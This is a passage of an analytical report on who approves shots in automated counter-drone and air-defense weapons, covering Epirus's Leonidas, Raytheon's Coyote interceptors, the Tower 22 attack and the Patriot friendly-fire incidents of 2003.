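A company spokesman quoted in *New Microwave Technology Can Disable Drone Swarms, Other Electronic Threats* (Uhland, 2026) said that a Leonidas needs only one or two operators, which suggests that Epirus expects somebody to be there, if only to supervise. *General Dynamics Demonstrates Leonidas C-UAS Capability on AGV* (White, 2026) reports that Leonidas can also connect to Anduril's Lattice, in which case the operator might approve an Epirus shot on an Anduril screen.

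Lowery's comments on the human role are rather general. In a November 2024 Axios interview, *Epirus CEO*, he predicted "full-on centaur warfare", in which people would do what they are good at alongside machines "that can be operated independently". He didn't discuss who approves a shot. Epirus went a little further in a later sponsored article in Breaking Defense, *America must adopt a Sixth Domain of warfare doctrine*, which assigns "speed and decision complexity" to machines and "strategic and ethical oversight" to humans.

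That kind of oversight fits a commander who sets the zone, hours and rules beforehand at least as well as an operator who presses a button. If machines handle both the complexity and the speed of the decision, little of the firing decision seems to be left for the operator. Lowery has also compared the one-to-many problem to Waymo's driverless cars, which deal with bicycles, cars and red lights all at once. No person approves each turn of the wheel in those cars, but he was talking about processing many objects, not about permission to fire.

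### Short range and a bright signal

Lowery accepts that Leonidas is a short-range weapon and that forces still need interceptors for other targets. He says Leonidas would have stopped the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. Epirus hasn't published exact ranges, but if the second generation only just covers the one-kilometer layer, the first reached only about 400 meters. A drone flying at 50 meters per second crosses that distance in eight seconds. Epirus aims to extend the range by adding power. Two linked systems should reach twice as far as one, and Lowery has described a theoretical array of 625 modules with roughly three times the range of the second generation.

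Firing also reveals where the weapon is. "I have a lot of concerns about that," Lowery told TWZ, saying that a receiver in St. Petersburg could detect a Leonidas transmitting in Kyiv. On standby it emits nothing except perhaps a little heat, so he suggested that crews fire briefly and then move. The Army's trailer-mounted version takes 15 to 20 minutes to go from packed up to firing, so it can't engage drones during that time after each move.

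This makes a permanent "force field", as Lowery often calls it, less attractive near an enemy with missiles. Crews who fire in short bursts must decide when to start each one, and a person could reasonably make that decision if the sensors give enough warning.

### Whether the weapon is ready

In 2023 Anduril's Christian Brose doubted that directed-energy weapons, which include lasers and microwaves, were ready. Anduril sells interceptors, so he was not neutral, but the Army's experience since then gives his view some support.

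The Army sent first-generation prototypes to the Middle East in 2024 and to the Indo-Pacific in 2025. Soldiers used one against a swarm in a live-fire exercise in the Philippines that April, according to a photo caption in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (Rozouvan, 2026). A separate system detected and tracked the drones, and the microwave weapon then disabled "identified targets", in Army Recognition's words. The soldiers therefore seem to have followed the ordinary engagement sequence more closely than the talk of force fields suggests.

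By August 2026 Lowery counted three overseas assessments. When Arena asked whether the system was combat-tested, he said only that it had deployed twice. In May an Epirus official told White the company expected a live operational deployment "soon".

Lowery had said the second generation's tests, planned for October 2025 at China Lake, California, would be "a defining moment", and that a formal Army purchase should follow if the systems performed as expected. Neither the Army nor Epirus appears to have published the results. Scoles reports that in June 2026 operators at White Sands, New Mexico, fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones, and all of them fell. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* called the event a likely "swan song" for the program.

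The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability System* (2026), updated on November 18, supports that view. The Army bought two more prototypes after the original four, plans no further purchases, and apparently won't field the weapon to its units. This decision doesn't prove that the tests went badly, since the researchers suggest that Congress ask for the reason. The Army may prefer something else. In June it was testing its own microwave weapon, Honey Badger, and pursuing a commercial alternative. But Lowery's measure of success was an Army purchase, and so far the Army has bought only prototypes.

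## Raytheon: Coyote interceptors and the record of automated air defense

The Army stopped at six Leonidas prototypes. By contrast, in 2023 it disclosed plans to buy as many as 6,000 explosive Coyotes and 700 reusable ones by 2029, according to The War Zone's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. Raytheon has a much longer history with automated air defense than Anduril or Epirus. Its Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people.

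### How LIDS and Coyote work

Coyote is the main weapon in an Army system called LIDS, short for Low, slow, small, unmanned aircraft Integrated Defeat System. Raytheon's KuRFS radar scans in every direction and tracks drones. The Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control software combines those tracks with data from other sensors and shows them to operators, who can then launch a Coyote. The Army has one version of LIDS on pallets for fixed bases and another on armored vehicles, which also carry a 30-millimeter cannon.

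Raytheon makes the radar and the interceptor but not the command software, so another company designs the screen where a soldier approves the shot. The Army has chosen Anduril's Lattice for counter-drone fire control, so Anduril may eventually design that screen.

The original Coyote was a propeller drone with a top speed of about 130 kilometers per hour, which was too slow for quick engagements. Raytheon therefore developed the single-use Block 2, which has a rocket boost at launch, a small jet engine and an explosive warhead. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* calls it "effectively an anti-drone surface-to-air guided missile".

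Block 3NK ("non-kinetic") circles in the air and disables drones without hitting them. Calibre Defence's *Raytheon demos Coyote Block 3 against drone swarms* noted that the interceptor mostly just flew past its targets in Raytheon's 2026 video, and guessed that it used electromagnetic energy. Tom Laliberty, who runs Raytheon's land and air defense business, confirmed in July 2026 that it carries a high-power microwave module (Fiorenza, 2026, *Farnborough 2026*). A net catches the interceptor afterwards so that it can fly again.

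Block 3NK thus carries a microwave weapon out to the drones, whereas Leonidas can only hit drones that come close. Operators can also recall Block 3NK, so, as with Anduril's Roadrunner, they could launch it before anyone has decided to attack.

### Tests, combat and contracts

In July 2021 Raytheon announced that a Coyote Block 3 had defeated a swarm of ten drones. The test had taken place at Yuma the previous December, according to Janes, and the team recovered, refurbished and reused the interceptor during the same event. In October Raytheon (2021) reported that various Coyotes had defeated every swarm in a ten-day Army test, but did not give the number of drones.

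In a 2023 release published by ASDNews as *Raytheon's KuRFS and Coyote Detect and Defeat UAS Targets*, Raytheon said its radar tracked a swarm of more than 30 drones, but Coyote shot down only "several targets, singles and swarms". Raytheon also said that Coyote met the test requirements against fast, maneuvering targets, so the objection that test drones often hover is weaker here.

In February, Raytheon (2026) announced that Block 3NK had defeated multiple swarms in an Army demonstration, again without giving a count. At Farnborough, Laliberty said that two Block 3NKs had intercepted all 19 drones they targeted, which suggests that one approval could cover nine or ten drones. But this is the company's own figure and covers only two interceptors, so it doesn't establish how reliably the next one would work.

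Combat use provides better evidence. An Army officer told The War Zone in October 2024 that Coyotes had made 170 kills in the Middle East, Africa and Europe. The Army then had them at 36 sites, all outside the United States. Evertiq's *Raytheon awarded $729 million in counter-drone contracts* (2026) reported that Raytheon now claims "hundreds of intercepts in combat", which is believable given the earlier Army figure.

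Coyote's part in the 2026 war with Iran is less clear. In August Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the Army's air and missile defense, said its units had neutralized more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones. The War Zone's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* gives no separate count for Coyote. It also quotes congressional testimony that American and partner forces together intercepted over 6,000 attack drones.

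These figures are good evidence that Coyote can destroy drones in a war, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate or an error rate because none of them includes misses or attacks on harmless objects.

On September 29, 2025, the Army awarded Raytheon a contract worth $5,039,629,681 for Coyote launchers, both kinds of interceptor and KuRFS radars. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Sep. 29, 2025* (2025), Raytheon was the only bidder, and funding will be set with each order. The $729 million award that Evertiq reported in November 2026 includes the first foreign sales, to Qatar and Jordan.

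### Raytheon's case for Coyote

Raytheon mostly argues that Coyote is "combat-proven" and affordable. Army Recognition, citing Bloomberg, puts a Coyote shot at about $120,000 and a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. Using Coyote against routine drone raids is therefore much cheaper and keeps Patriots available for ballistic missiles.

Coyote looks less affordable when compared with the drones it targets. Each Coyote costs about $120,000, while Iran's Shahed attack drones cost $30,000 to $50,000. The War Zone reported in 2026 that interceptors used in Ukraine cost about $15,000 each. The reusable Block 3NK could narrow these gaps, depending on its price and how many flights it survives.

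Raytheon also said in the 2023 release that Coyote had demonstrated "reduced engagement timelines to defeat multiple threats". It did not say which steps had become shorter, and it credited improvements to both hardware and software, so some of the reduction could have come before launch.

Most of Raytheon's other statements about speed concern the missile. A Pentagon catalog, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Kinetic Drone Defense*, likewise mentions a shorter "time to target". In October 2026 Raytheon announced three tests of an upgraded Block 2 with a rocket motor. Raytheon wants the motor to speed up launch and flight and shorten the time between shots (Seapower Magazine's *RTX's Raytheon completes three successful tests of new Coyote upgrades* (2026)).

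A faster interceptor gives the operator more time. In the hypothetical attack by fifty drones, cutting its flight from 20 seconds to 10 would let one person approve 18 shots instead of 16. Shortening the interval between shots would matter more. With a single approval for the whole group, cutting that interval from 5 seconds to 2 would let the launcher fire 35 interceptors instead of 14 in the time available. Trying to stop drones as far away as possible, a goal Laliberty explained in Shephard Media's sponsored article *Proving counter-UAS effectiveness against enemy drones*, could also leave time for a second shot.

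None of these statements covers who should approve the shot. Fiorenza's account of Raytheon's July 2026 briefings includes payloads, foreign interest and the 19 intercepted drones, but not operator approval or autonomous engagement. Raytheon does advertise "collaborative autonomy" for another Coyote, the LE SR, which does reconnaissance and strike missions. According to Defense and Munitions, the term means connecting with nearby sensors and systems.

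Raytheon's silence therefore does not show whether it shares Brose's view that air defense has to operate faster than people can, or favors having a person approve every target. It may consider this a matter for the Army, which sets the rules of engagement and buys the command software from others.

### Tower 22: four minutes and no decision

On January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a U.S. outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Army's investigation found a problem other than slow human reactions. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the investigation report, but the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages.

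About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received a warning that militias were talking online about a strike. At 5:31 a.m. an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south. The watch team and its surveillance camera were following an American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or told people to take cover, and it exploded four minutes after it appeared.

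Detection worked at least in part, but neither the radars nor the crew identified the drone. The radars couldn't classify objects as drones, and soldiers on the watch told investigators they hadn't seen the drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The investigators blamed the crew for not examining the track, but also described exhaustion after 12-hour shifts, poor training and confusion about responsibilities. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew didn't feel empowered to make important decisions.

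Tower 22 was also poorly equipped. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the regional headquarters, had turned down requests for a better radar and a system that could shoot drones down. Early press reports placed Coyote at the base, though The Intercept (2024) noted that the Army had not confirmed this. According to the investigation, the base had only electronic warfare systems against drones, so the attack does not show how well Coyote works.

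Human decision time was not the main constraint, since the crew never got as far as deciding whether to fire. At five seconds per approval, as in the earlier example, four minutes would have allowed 48 approvals, and there was only one drone.

This is still a strong argument for automating detection and warning. Software that recognized the object as a probable drone and sounded an alarm could have sent people to the bunkers without anyone approving a shot. Within days, an American official told reporters that troops needed better detection to give them more time (The Spokesman-Review).

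A weapon with supervised autonomy doesn't depend on a tired crew noticing the threat. It might have saved the three soldiers if the base had owned one and the sensors had identified the drone correctly. With the sensors the base actually had, the weapon would have had to distinguish between an unidentified object and a friendly drone coming in to land.

Six American service members died in an Iranian attack on Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, on March 1, 2026. Senator Baldwin's office has since pressed the Pentagon to publish its investigation and explain why it denied requests for drone defenses at the port before the war.

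### Patriot: when the crew trusted the wrong label

Patriot is a much larger weapon than Coyote, built to stop aircraft and missiles. Its automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, is an early example of supervised autonomy. It also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thought so much automation was reasonable for Safeguard but wrong for Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Patriot's software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual situations badly, and operators had few chances to influence what it did.

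The Army at first advised Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but it reversed that advice after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley's warnings the following year had no effect. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts how, during the 1991 war, a timing error in Raytheon's software kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several faults that contributed. The Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should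 have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

The battery sent the jet an electronic challenge, but the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler check. Its communications gear was still on the way from the United States, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to a US Central Command report described by FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

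The British account describes the crew launching the missile under their rules of engagement. A person was therefore involved, but their decision added very little because the crew had hardly any information except the computer's label and had been trained to believe it.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, so its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Commanders had meanwhile tried to add a second check by keeping launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode.

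That precaution failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Hawley, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired an interceptor, which looked for the missile with its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

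An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how Raytheon and the Army developed the system. It cites a Defense Science Board review that found Patriot's identification equipment performed poorly, a fault already known from training exercises. The review recommended "more operator involvement and control".

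More human involvement helps only if operators can use it effectively. Hawley wrote that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in correctly. He complained that officials treated human control as little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The Army later improved training and oversight, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

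Even so, Hawley accepted that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires an automatic mode, and he warned that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed. His view supports the argument from speed, and he had little reason to overstate the technology's merits. But he would allow automatic modes only with crews who know when the system is likely to be wrong and who practice on difficult cases.

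The mistakes also led the Air Force to take away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, after the F/A-18 was shot down. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

### Small drones in shared airspace

Defenders of automated counter-drone weapons can reasonably reply to the Patriot cases that small drones rarely carry people. If software mistakes a friendly quadcopter for a hostile one, the mistake destroys only a drone. This makes wrong shots much easier to accept over empty sea or a front line where no crewed aircraft fly low.

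The Patriot crews killed three airmen whose aircraft they had mistaken for missiles. Counter-drone software could similarly label an aircraft with people aboard a drone, or an interceptor could hit a crewed aircraft on the way to its target. Coyote Block 2 is meant for drones of up to 1,320 pounds, which was for years also the American weight limit for most light sport airplanes. Size alone therefore won't always distinguish the two, which is a bigger problem if the airplane's transponder is off or broken, as the Tornado's identification equipment apparently was.

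Raytheon has at least addressed the safety of crewed aircraft. It said in its 2021 release that KuRFS and the Army's command software had provided an air picture "assuring manned aircraft safety of flight" throughout the Coyote engagements. This is useful evidence that the system can track known aircraft during a test. But the Army controls who flies over a test range, so the test does not show whether the system can handle the difficult case of an unexpected aircraft.

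In October 2024, American officials told reporters they weren't interested, for the time being, in using interceptors or directed-energy weapons to defend domestic bases. The War Zone listed collateral damage and confusing legal authorities among the obstacles. The Pentagon has since relaxed that position and plans to try lasers and microwaves at five domestic bases.

The second of the two Texas laser incidents that Scoles reported is the clearer example of misidentification, because the target was a friendly drone. Nobody has confirmed that the first target was a balloon. Neither incident is evidence that software chose the wrong target by itself, but they suggest that adding a person doesn't guarantee correct identification, even when there is a single object in the sky rather than a swarm.
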